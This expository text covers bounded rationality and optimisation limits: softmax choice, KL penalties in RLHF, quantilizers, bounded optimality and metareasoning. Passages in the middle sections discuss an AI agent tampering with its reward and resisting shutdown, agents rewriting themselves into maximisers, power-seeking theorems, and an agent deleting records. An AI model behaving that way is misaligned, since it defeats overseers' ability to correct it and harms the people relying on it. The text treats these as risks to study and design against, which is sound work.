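Suppose an agent has three actions with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0, and a default that picks each a third of the time. With β = 5, the weights are e⁵ ≈ 148, e⁴ ≈ 55 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The agent often takes the second-best action but almost never the worst. With β = 20, the probability of the best action rises to about 0.98. As β approaches zero, the agent's choices approach its default, and as β grows without limit, the agent approaches perfect rationality.

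Randomizing can be the best policy here because choosing one action with certainty carries a larger penalty. At β = 5, always taking the best action would yield 1 minus a penalty of 0.22, or 0.78. The softmax policy yields 0.94 minus a penalty of 0.10, or 0.84.

The default matters as much as the utilities. If the default gives the best action a probability of only 1% and splits the rest evenly among the other actions, then at β = 5 the agent takes the best action about 5% of the time and the second-best 93% of the time.

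Ortega and Braun base their penalty on three assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down possibilities: the amount depends only on probabilities, the amounts for successive steps add up, and less probable results require more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. They compare it to the work needed to squeeze a gas molecule into a smaller part of a box, which follows the same formula. This is a good argument for the penalty if the assumptions hold, but the computing time a real program needs may have little to do with how improbable its answer was.

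Ortega and Braun also connect softmax choice with satisficing. An agent that had to work out the best policy given its own limits would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational one, so they suppose instead that the agent samples options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when its resources run out. An observer can then describe its choices with the softmax formula, where β stands for the number of samples. They prove that the two descriptions converge as the number of samples grows, but this is partly because both end up choosing the best option every time. With fewer samples they can differ noticeably. In the example above, an agent that keeps the best of five random draws gets the best action 87% of the time, compared with 73% for softmax at β = 5. Unlike softmax, sampling also ignores how much better one option is than another.

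### The same penalty in language-model training

AI developers use nearly the same trade-off to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on this score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to w times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is often the language model before this stage of training.

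The weight w takes the place of 1/β, so the ideal result is again a softmax, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/w). Training only approximates this result. The formula applies to whole responses, while the model still picks one token at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

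*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with the response's rank among the reference model's own responses. Ideal training then makes only the top 23% of responses more likely when the penalty weight w is 0.1, the top 5% when it is 0.01, and the top 1% when it is 0.001. It follows from the softmax formula that at w = 0.1 no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as before. Ordinary rewards have no such fixed limit, because one response may score far above all the others.

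The penalty keeps a model near its starting point only while the reference model stays fixed. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the latest version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that k rounds of this have the same ideal result as one round with a penalty k times weaker. In its experiments, however, replacing the reference led to better true performance than weakening the penalty, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

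Not every current model has this anchor. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large-scale training has succeeded without a KL penalty, including work that improved reasoning with rewards based on fixed rules. It also calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting that reward.

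### Why an agent might stop short on purpose

If the measure of success is accurate, more optimisation is better, apart from the resources it uses. But a search for the highest score tends to find any places where the measure is wrong. For example, a robot cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects is unlikely to start dumping dirt by accident, but a thorough search for ways to raise its score will find that it can dump dirt and collect it again.

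*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent able to tamper with its own reward signal could give itself the maximum reward at every moment for as long as it kept running. The policy with the highest expected reward would then include stopping people from switching it off. A real training process may never find that policy, but the argument gives designers a reason not to aim for the maximum.

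A perfectly rational agent could allow for errors in its goal by treating the reward it sees only as evidence of what people want, but this helps only if the agent can find out where the errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes environments in which each state displays a reward between 0 and 1, a few states display a false one, and the agent has no way to tell which. Even an agent that treats the displayed reward as evidence comes to prefer one state, and in the worst case that state is nearly worthless and the agent stays there forever. The agent can avoid this if it can learn about a state while in other states, for instance by asking a person, because it can then compare reports. The majority report is right as long as fewer than half of the states the reports come from are corrupt.

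When nobody can supply such information, the remaining option is to optimise less. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* argues that this may be the normal situation for very capable agents, because people disagree about what is valuable and any formula that captured it might be too complicated to compute or check. The project behind it gives agents ranges to hit, such as bringing a spaceship to a certain point in a week with a standard deviation of at most 100 km. Many plans usually meet such a target, so the agent can choose among them by general safety criteria, such as how much they change the surroundings. In 2024 the work was still exploratory and had reached no clear conclusions.

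### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which stops short of the maximum and comes with a guarantee; MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. The designer chooses a fraction q and a default probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human professional would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the default probability, and picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to their default probabilities.

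The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Cutting the list down to a fraction q and rescaling makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action impossible (an action on the boundary falls in between). So for every action:

p(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q

Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ p(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(a)·h(a)

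Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the default. If the professionals cause a disaster 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most 1% of the time. It reaches 1% only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top tenth. A maximiser has no such limit, because the single action it picks may be a disastrous one. The designer needs to know only that the default rarely takes harmful actions, not which actions are harmful. The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the default does, because it gives the best actions as much probability as that limit allows.

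Softmax choice protects less well than quantilization against a single misjudged action. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, the default picks each equally often, and the agent assigns a utility of 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. A softmax agent with β = 20 takes that action almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it 1% of the time, which is much safer if the utility of 1 is a mistake.

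*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* tests the idea mathematically in environments with false rewards. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those that display a reward above some threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − t of the states display a reward of t or more for any threshold t, the best guarantee comes from a threshold of about 0.968. At least 3.2% of the states then qualify, so at most about 3% of the qualifying states are corrupt. The agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94, about 0.06 less than an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, agents that always choose a single preferred state can lose almost all of the reward.

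The randomness helps because the errors are concentrated in the states an optimiser would choose. If corrupt states were scattered at random, picking a state at random would be no safer than picking the best. It also matters what the agent randomises over. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example with one honest state, one corrupt state that looks slightly better, and many actions, nearly all of which lead to the corrupt one. A softmax agent, which randomises over actions, ends up in the corrupt state almost all the time, while an agent that picks at random between the two states ends up there half the time.

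### Lost performance and unsafe defaults

A quantilizer usually misses the exceptional actions that make a powerful optimiser valuable. In the example with 1,000 actions, the one with utility 1 might be a real discovery, and the quantilizer would miss it 99% of the time. The loss is small if many good actions exist. For example, if the utilities of the default's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth averages 0.95. The loss is large if one action is worth more than all the rest, as may be true of research problems. Lowering q recovers some of the performance, but halving q doubles the bound on expected harm.

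The guarantee also depends on how safe the default is. Ten times the default's risk is tolerable if that risk is small, but may not be if it is moderate. Designers would have to know how often the default leads to disaster, and their records may not include rare disasters. A default that picks actions uniformly at random can be dangerous where many possible actions do damage. Human behaviour is a better default for familiar tasks. It is less reassuring when the task is new and people have little experience with it, or when an action is safe only because the person taking it would notice trouble and stop.

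Repetition weakens the guarantee further. A 1% risk on each of 100 independent decisions gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for the default. The increase can be larger for plans that need several steps. Suppose a harmful plan needs three particular steps, and the default takes each one 1% of the time, completing the plan once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 may take each step 10% of the time and complete the plan once in a thousand attempts, a thousand times as often as the default. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

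Quantilizing whole plans restores the original bound, but the number of plans grows far too fast to rank them one by one. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* solves this computational problem with a polynomial-time algorithm for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state. The designer still needs a safe default.

### A satisficer's freedom to build a maximiser

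An acceptance level can't rule out maximising, because a satisficer can choose any option that meets the level, and building a powerful maximiser may be one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might find becoming a maximiser the easiest way to reach its level. A maximiser with the same utility function would expect to do at least as well by that function, so a satisficer that has trouble reaching its level could turn itself into one.

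A reader of that essay gave the example of a game show contestant who satisfices with a target of 9 paperclips on average. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and could expect 9, so rewriting herself as a maximiser would let her reach a target she would otherwise miss.

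Other readers replied that the example depends on how one defines satisficing. If the contestant's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, she expects 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. But an agent with capped utility already maximises that utility. It may go to great lengths to raise its chance of having 9 paperclips from 99.9% to 99.99%, which is the kind of behaviour the cap was supposed to prevent.

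*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a more general result. Suppose an agent that keeps running can reach many more outcomes than one that lets itself be switched off. Then, for most ways of shuffling a utility function's values among the outcomes, a maximiser is at least as likely to keep running as to stop. The same holds for satisficers, and for quantilizers whose default distribution is uniform. This undermines the hope that aiming below the maximum is enough to prevent an agent from resisting shutdown. The theorem does not give the probability that any particular agent will resist, though, because real designers do not pick goals by shuffling.

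A quantilizer with a well-chosen, non-uniform default is better protected. If the trusted professionals would build a maximiser in one case out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one case out of 100,000. MIRI offers this as the answer to the objection. The protection disappears if the professionals routinely hand their work to powerful optimisers, because delegation would then be an ordinary action under the default. The project on aspiration-based agents forbids its agents to maximise, but in 2024 a rule against causing others to maximise was still beyond its scope.

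## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Satisficing, softmax choice and quantilization each fix the form of the decision rule and leave the designer a number to set, such as an acceptance level. A designer who sets the number perfectly may still have the wrong form of rule. Bounded optimality covers both choices because it compares every program the machine can run.

### The definition

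Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program l_opt in parallel with the perfectly rational agent function f_opt:

f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M)

"Argmax" means the candidate that makes the quantity after it largest. M is the machine, and L(M) is the set of programs it can run. Both lines use the same environments E and the same utility function to define V.

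In the second line, the designer chooses a program l from L(M) instead of an agent function f from all the functions one could write down. V(l, M, E) is the average utility the agent gets when M runs l at M's speed, so the same program may score higher on a faster machine.

Some program always meets this standard. M has a finite memory, so L(M) is a finite list, and at least one program on it must have the highest score. The list may not include a program that produces f_opt, though. The definition also does not help anyone find the best program. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce the identity of" l_opt for chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory.

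Optimising programs instead of actions can change what counts as good behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, they defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the machines mostly cooperate. This is a bounded-optimality result with a limit on memory instead of speed.

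### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that has three decision procedures. The fastest takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, the next takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it arrives, the agent acts on the best answer it has, or gets nothing if it has none.

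Suppose the program runs all three in order. The quick answer is ready at 2 seconds and the middle one at 7. The slow one would be ready at 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time and after 7 seconds 30% of the time, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of every other sensible program:

| Program | Answers ready at (seconds) | Value |
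|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, middle | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Middle, slow | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| Quick, middle, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers but does worse overall than the middle one, because it finishes in time in only 30% of cases, compared with 50%. Since its answers are worth 0.7, it would have to finish in time in at least 36% of cases to match the middle procedure's 0.25.

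The ranking depends on the environment and the machine. If the agent knows the deadline will come at 8 seconds, it should run the slow procedure alone and score 0.7. On a machine twice as fast, with the original uncertain deadline, the slow procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds and be worth 0.46, while the middle one would be worth 0.38.

Running the quick procedure before the middle one gains nothing here. It supplies an answer when the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, but it delays the better answer from 5 seconds to 7, and the two effects cancel exactly because quality is proportional to run time in this example. More often, the first second of run time improves the answer more than the tenth. Suppose one procedure gives 0.4 after 1 second and another gives 0.7 after 5 seconds. Alone they are worth 0.36 and 0.35, but running the first and then the second is worth 0.48.

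### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences in a simulation of a machine that reads zip codes and sorts letters into bins. The machine must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. A correct reading earns 1 and a misreading earns 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time.

The simulated sorter could choose from 40 neural networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that accuracy rises with run time t as 1 − exp(−0.9t), which gives 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picks the network that finishes before the next letter arrives 50% of the time, and the other uses 90%.

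They proved that some best sequence always runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, that still leaves about a trillion (2^40) possible sequences. But long sequences can be built from short ones. Adding a network that finishes at time t raises a sequence's value by the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline comes after t. So a table listing the best sequence that ends with each network at each time gives the best sequence overall after roughly a million steps.

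The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware because it rejected fewer letters. Its short first network supplied an answer even if the next letter came early. The 90% rule of thumb did badly when letters came three seconds apart or less, and the 50% rule did badly when they came more than five seconds apart.

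In another test, the average gap stayed at 20 seconds but the gaps varied more. The sequence's performance barely changed, and its lead over the best single network grew. Because a bounded-optimal sequence is by definition the best one for a particular arrival pattern, the test is good evidence that a sequence can handle variation its designer knows about, but little evidence about patterns the designer did not expect. The 7% figure also depends on the assumed accuracy curve.

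### Learning the procedures

The mail sorter's designer knew how accurate each network was. More often a designer has to train the procedures and estimate their quality from examples, and Russell and Subramanian proved a bound on how much this costs. Suppose a learning method produces one procedure for each run time. Let ε be the most by which any of these falls short of the best possible procedure with the same run time, and let ε_q be the largest error in the estimates of their quality. If the designer then builds the sequence l that looks best according to the estimates:

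V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The ε is there because even the right sequence would consist of slightly inferior procedures. The ε_q counts twice because the quality estimates may make the right sequence look worse than it is by up to ε_q, and the chosen one look better than it is by up to the same amount.

For each procedure, the learning method fails to achieve ε with probability at most δ, and the estimate is off by more than ε_q with probability at most δ_q. If l_opt contains m procedures, the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q). For example, with ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01, δ = δ_q = 0.001 and m = 5, the learned program is within 0.04 of the best one with probability greater than 99%.

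The theorem assumes that the learner gets close to the best available procedure, which need not be right. For some kinds of procedure, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the procedure's complexity and the required accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the run times and the deadline distribution, and that future cases resemble the training examples.

### Allowing for a faster machine

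A small change to the machine can change which program is best, so general theorems about l_opt are hard to prove. Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they measure the speed of algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They care whether sorting n items takes time proportional to n² or to n log n, but not whether each step takes twice as long as it needs to.

Asymptotic bounded optimality allows the same slack. A program l has this property if, for some constant k, l does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as M as any other program does on M. In the version that Russell and Subramanian mostly use, "as well" refers to the worst case among environments of a given complexity, and the condition applies only above some level of complexity. They add that the property is desirable unless k is enormous. For example, an exhaustive chess program that needs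 a machine 10^50 times as fast has no practical use.

With this slack, one program can handle any deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent runs them in that order. Suppose the actual deadline is at time t. The first deadline on the list that is at least t is less than 2t. Running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than twice that long, so less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them before t, with an answer at least as good as any program on the original machine could have produced by then.

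For the three procedures above, the list is nothing, quick, quick, slow. On the faster machine, the slow procedure's answer is ready after 2.75 seconds, and the program is worth 0.55 with the uncertain deadline. The best program designed for that machine and deadline would be worth 0.58, so the designer loses only 0.03 here by not knowing when the deadline will come.

The agent still has to know when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the agent can wait for it. If time costs money, the agent needs an aspiration level at which to stop, so a nearly optimal design can include a satisficing rule as one of its parts.

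### The designer's assumptions

The definition requires the designer to specify which environments the agent will meet and how often. For a mail sorter, the post office's records may supply this information. An agent that browses the web will meet situations that nobody listed, so a program that does best on average across the listed environments may still perform poorly.

Perfect rationality has the same weakness, because E appears in the definition of f_opt too. The universal program above removes part of the difficulty, since its designer doesn't need to know how the value of an answer falls with time. But the designer still needs to know how good each answer is likely to be, and a faster machine doesn't provide that knowledge.

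Psychologists who use bounded optimality to explain human behaviour study this mismatch. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, distinguish the environments to which an agent has adapted from the one in which an observer tests it. In their example, the chance of needing a fact in ordinary life falls as time passes, so a memory that lets old facts fade may be the best one, even if it looks defective in an experiment that tests old facts as often as new ones. A well-designed agent can therefore do badly on a test, but knowing why doesn't make it any safer to use in the new setting.

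Environments also change, sometimes because of the agent's own actions. Russell and Subramanian expected that an agent too small to hold one program that works well in all conditions would have to keep rewriting its program as conditions changed. Their learning theorem does not cover this case.

### The cost of finding the program

Finding the best program for a task can be much harder than doing the task. Russell and Subramanian thought strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve once designers went beyond simple lists of procedures. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that bounded optimality avoids the arbitrary threshold of satisficing but is hard to apply. It cites the AI researcher Shlomo Zilberstein, who in 2008 found very few successful examples of bounded optimality and thought other methods were more promising.

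There is also a risk of infinite regress. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent with limited resources must use some of them to decide how to use the rest. If the agent must also make that decision in the best possible way, it seems to need another level of deliberation, and then another.

Lewis and colleagues reply that the work of finding a program is separate from the work of running it. Someone else can search for the program beforehand, and the agent only has to run the result. For example, a postal service can reasonably use a month of computing to find a program that will sort millions of letters. If the program decides what to think about, V already includes the time this takes, so there is no need for a further level.

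This reply is convincing when a designer searches once and the agent uses the result many times. It is weaker for an agent that designs its own programs while it works, since the search uses that agent's own computing resources. The designer must also decide when to stop looking for a better program, and l_opt doesn't help with that decision. In practice, designers can use the definition to compare candidates. If another program does better on the same machine and in the same environments, the present one is not bounded optimal.

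### Judging a single decision

For a perfectly rational agent, the best policy takes the best action in every situation, as the Bellman equation expresses. The forum post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* argues, as Russell does, that when computation is limited, one can judge a policy only as a whole.

The post's example uses a hash function, which scrambles a string of symbols in a way that is very hard to reverse. An agent sees the scrambled version of a random string of 128 digits, each one of 16 possible symbols, including the letter e. It has to guess how many times e occurs in the original. The answer in the example is 10, so 10 was the best guess. But no practical program can recover the original, so the best program probably gives the same guess every time. That guess should be 128/16 = 8. The post gives 32 because it counts bits instead of digits. Readers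 pointed out that several strings can have the same scrambled version, which makes "the original" ambiguous, but a scrambling function that never maps two strings to the same result would fix this.

It would be odd to blame the agent for saying 8. Lewis and colleagues hold that a limited agent's choice can be optimal only in the sense that an optimal program would make it.

Even that does not always settle what the agent should do. In the example with three procedures, running the middle one alone and running the quick one first are both bounded optimal. If the deadline comes at 3 seconds, the program that runs only the middle procedure has no answer, while the other has one worth 0.2. At 6 seconds, their answers are worth 0.5 and 0.2. An investigator who looked at only one of these cases could conclude that the program that did worse was badly designed. To judge a single failure fairly,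 the investigator would have to ask whether some change to the program would have prevented it without losing more in other cases.

### Trained models and the resources they use

Russell and Subramanian predicted in 1995 that learning would play a large part in discovering bounded-optimal designs, and that the details of those designs might be "rather arcane". Both predictions fit large language models well. The network's architecture and the chips that run it correspond to the machine M, and each possible setting of the network's weights is a program. Training searches these settings for one that scores well on average over the training tasks.

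The resemblance has limits. Training changes the weights in small steps from their starting values. Nobody has shown that it ends near the best setting, whereas the learning theorem assumes a method that reliably does. The training tasks may also differ from the tasks users bring, and the training score may not fully match what users want. The score may also ignore how much computation the model uses. A model that reasons before it acts partly determines how long it runs, so if training rewards only correct answers, the best program by that score may think for much longer than a user would pay for.

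Several proposals from 2026 measure this effort. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) divides the effort an agent used on a task by the minimum the task required, so a result of 5 means five times the necessary effort. It regards an agent that guards against every conceivable risk on a trivial task as irrational. The ratio is a useful measure of waste over many tasks, but it can mislead about a single task. Suppose a check costs $1, and one task in 20 hides an error that would cost $50. Checking every task costs $1 per task and avoids an average loss of $2.50, so the best program that cannot tell the tasks apart always checks, even though 19 out of 20 checks turn out to be unnecessary.

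*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead measures how much help an agent needs. It fixes a required level of performance and a budget of work, which covers reading observations, choosing computations, using their results and updating beliefs. A task's difficulty for an agent is the length of the shortest extra input that would let the agent reach the required level within the budget. An agent that could solve a puzzle unaided in a day might need a long hint to solve it in a minute.

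The computer scientist Ian Foster applies the same idea to correctness. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that engineers usually ask whether a program's output meets a specification, separately from what the output cost to compute. He suggests judging an agent's decision relative to the information, time and resources it had when it decided. One of the measures he discusses is regret:

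regret = V* − V(π)

Here V(π) is the value the agent's policy achieves, and V* is the value of the best policy with full information. The agent still scores worse on this measure for lacking information it could not have had. Replacing V* with V(l_opt, M, E) would allow for all the agent's limits. Nobody knows that value for a language-model agent, but the best result that any rival system achieves with the same information and computing resources is a lower bound on it.

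Foster also points out that engineers cannot inspect such an agent's plan before deployment, because the agent makes the plan only after receiving its goal. They have to assess whatever generates the plans, which is close to assessing a program instead of its individual actions.

An agent judged optimal for its resources can still harm the people who rely on it. For example, an agent that deletes a company's records because it had no time to check may have run the best program available. Foster therefore also specifies states that an agent must never enter, whatever its resources. He recommends enforcing these limits with a small, trusted piece of software outside the agent, which blocks a forbidden action however the agent arrived at it.

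## Deciding how long to think

In the example with three procedures, the designer decided in advance how long the agent would think. An agent can also use metareasoning to decide this while it works, by comparing the benefits of thinking longer with the drawbacks. A chess player does this when she spends ten minutes on a sharp position and two seconds on an obvious recapture.

### The value of a computation

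Thinking about a decision helps only if it might change what the agent does. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a theory in 1991. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is:

VOC(c) = E[max EU(a) after c] − max EU(a) now − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of the action that will look best after c, averaged over the results c might have.

Suppose action A is worth 0.5, and action B is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.1. B's expected utility is 0.45, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 0.5. If the agent first works out what B is worth, it takes B when B is worth 0.8 and A otherwise, and gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Thinking first raises expected utility by 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if the time spent thinking reduces utility by less than that.

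The gain from thinking depends on how uncertain the agent is about B. If B were worth either 0.9 or 0, its expected utility would still be 0.45, but working out which would gain the agent 0.20. If B were worth either 0.49 or 0.41, the agent would choose A in both cases, so thinking would gain it nothing.

The main drawback of thinking longer is delay. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) subtracts the loss due to delay from the benefit of thinking, assuming the two can be separated. This is reasonable if a minute's delay reduces the value of the outcome by the same amount whichever action the agent takes. It fails if the agent is choosing between options A and B, and B is an offer that expires in a minute, because thinking then lowers the value of B but not of A.

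Some computations are useful only as a step towards others. The full definition of a computation's value, in *Learning to select computations* (2017), therefore assumes that the agent will also choose its later computations optimally, and subtracts a penalty for each computation. The agent stops thinking when no computation has a positive value. Calculating this value is usually intractable, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, the myopic value of computation, which assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next computation.

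The shortcut can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose A is worth 0.6, and B is worth 1 if two lines of play both work and 0 otherwise. Each line works half the time, independently of the other. Checking one line can raise B's expected utility from 0.25 to 0.5 at most, which is still less than A's, so a myopic agent checks nothing and takes A. A more patient agent checks one line and, if it works, checks the other. It takes B if both work and A otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. If each check reduces utility by 0.02, the average reduction is 0.03, which leaves the patient agent 0.07 better off than the myopic one.

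### Answers that improve with time

An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and its answers tend to get better the longer it runs. Chess programs do this through iterative deepening, searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the last search they finished. Repeating the shallow searches adds little time, because each extra level takes several times as long as the one before.

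With such an algorithm, the agent can keep thinking as long as another second improves the answer by more than the delay reduces its value. Suppose the average quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − 2^(−t), which gives 0.5 after one second, 0.75 after two and about 0.94 after four. If each second of delay reduces the answer's value by 0.05, the agent should stop after four seconds, because the fourth adds about 0.06 to the quality and the fifth would add only about 0.03. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.20, the agent should stop after two.

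This rule assumes that each second of thinking adds less than the last. If an algorithm makes no progress for ten seconds and then finds the answer, an agent that looks only one second ahead will give up too early. The rule also uses only averages, and an agent that watches its own progress can do better. If a chess program has ranked the same move first at the last five search depths, a deeper search will probably confirm that move, so searching further is less useful than it would be if the top move kept changing.

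### Thinking about thinking

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Suppose that finding out what B is worth would bring a net gain of 0.03, after subtracting 0.12 for the computation involved. An agent that uses up 0.05 establishing this would have done better to take A at once. Checking first whether that calculation was worth doing would take computation too, which starts the regress described earlier.

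Deciding what to think about can be even harder than the original decision. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes an agent with several possible actions and N units of effort for evaluating them. Each action has a tree of possible test results, and after each test the agent must choose which action to test next. Choosing the tests is itself a planning problem, with the same explosion in the number of plans.

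Designers can stop the regress with a rule fixed in advance, such as a limit on how far ahead a chess program looks. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, but following it takes almost no computation. Russell and Subramanian mention a more flexible method that does part of the metareasoning beforehand, so that the running program can quickly estimate how much a computation would help.

An agent can also learn the rule through training. *Learning to select computations* treats thinking as a sequence of moves, one of which is to stop. Each computation gives a small negative reward, and stopping gives a reward equal to the value of the action that looks best at that point. A learner can practise on many problems and then apply its policy to new ones with little computation.

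Bounded optimality also ends the regress, because it optimises the whole program, and the program's score already reflects the time it spends choosing what to compute. Like a learned policy, though, such a program may work badly on unfamiliar problems.

None of these answers makes every decision about thinking optimal, but they don't need to. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that some metareasoning can be better than none or a full calculation, and that even myopic methods have outperformed planners with no metareasoning.

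### Counting the cost of thought

Psychologists use the same trade-off to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a decision as the h that maximises:

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

Here h ranges over the heuristics that a person's brain can carry out. The cost term is the value that the time and mental effort would have had in other uses. Lieder and Griffiths start from bounded optimality, which scores a mind over a whole lifetime, and divide the lifetime into separate decisions. They subtract this cost from each decision's score because the decision takes resources from the others. They avoid the regress by assuming that people already have good heuristics for most decisions, through evolution, childhood development and learning, and so rarely have to solve this problem themselves.

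A researcher using the method assumes a set of mental operations and how much time and effort each takes, derives the best heuristic, and compares it with what people do. In one case, a computer search derived a new rule for choosing between gambles when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. A person following the rule considers only what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome, and takes the first gamble that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this rule for just the kind of problem where it is best. Because the prediction came before the experiment, this is better evidence for the method than an explanation of an error psychologists already knew about.

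Other results are more mixed. In studies of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but followed the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In some tests of perception, they gathered more evidence than was worthwhile.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from recommending a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. In their reply, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), they describe resource-rational analysis as an advance in method. This dispute matters less to a designer, who can use the formula as a goal whether or not people meet it.

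### Do reasoning models think harder when it helps?

Reasoning models produce a variable number of tokens before they answer. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) investigated whether such models use tokens sensibly even when training did not penalize them for using more. Their puzzles are like working out which two of several switches control a lamp. The model sees 3 to 16 switches (3 to 120 possible pairs) and a record of several trials, each listing the positions of the switches and whether the lamp came on. It can test one pair after another against the whole record, or go through the trials one by one and cross off the pairs that don't fit. The second method requires keeping track of more but can be much faster.

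Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 puzzles to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next. As the number of switches grew, the models moved from testing pairs of switches to crossing them off. They did so less when the lamp came on only if exactly one of the two switches was on. Under that rule, a single trial usually rules out fewer pairs. Responses also grew longer with more switches and more trials. R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout, but V3 soon fell to around chance or below when it had to answer without reasoning.

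The evidence from Hu and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. The numbers of pairs and trials explained only a modest part of the choice of method, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16 (0 would mean they explained nothing). The experiment also did not establish that the models stopped when further thought was no longer worth the extra computation. Longer responses to harder puzzles don't show this, because a program that always works through every possibility also takes longer on harder puzzles. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that the longer responses may reflect trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

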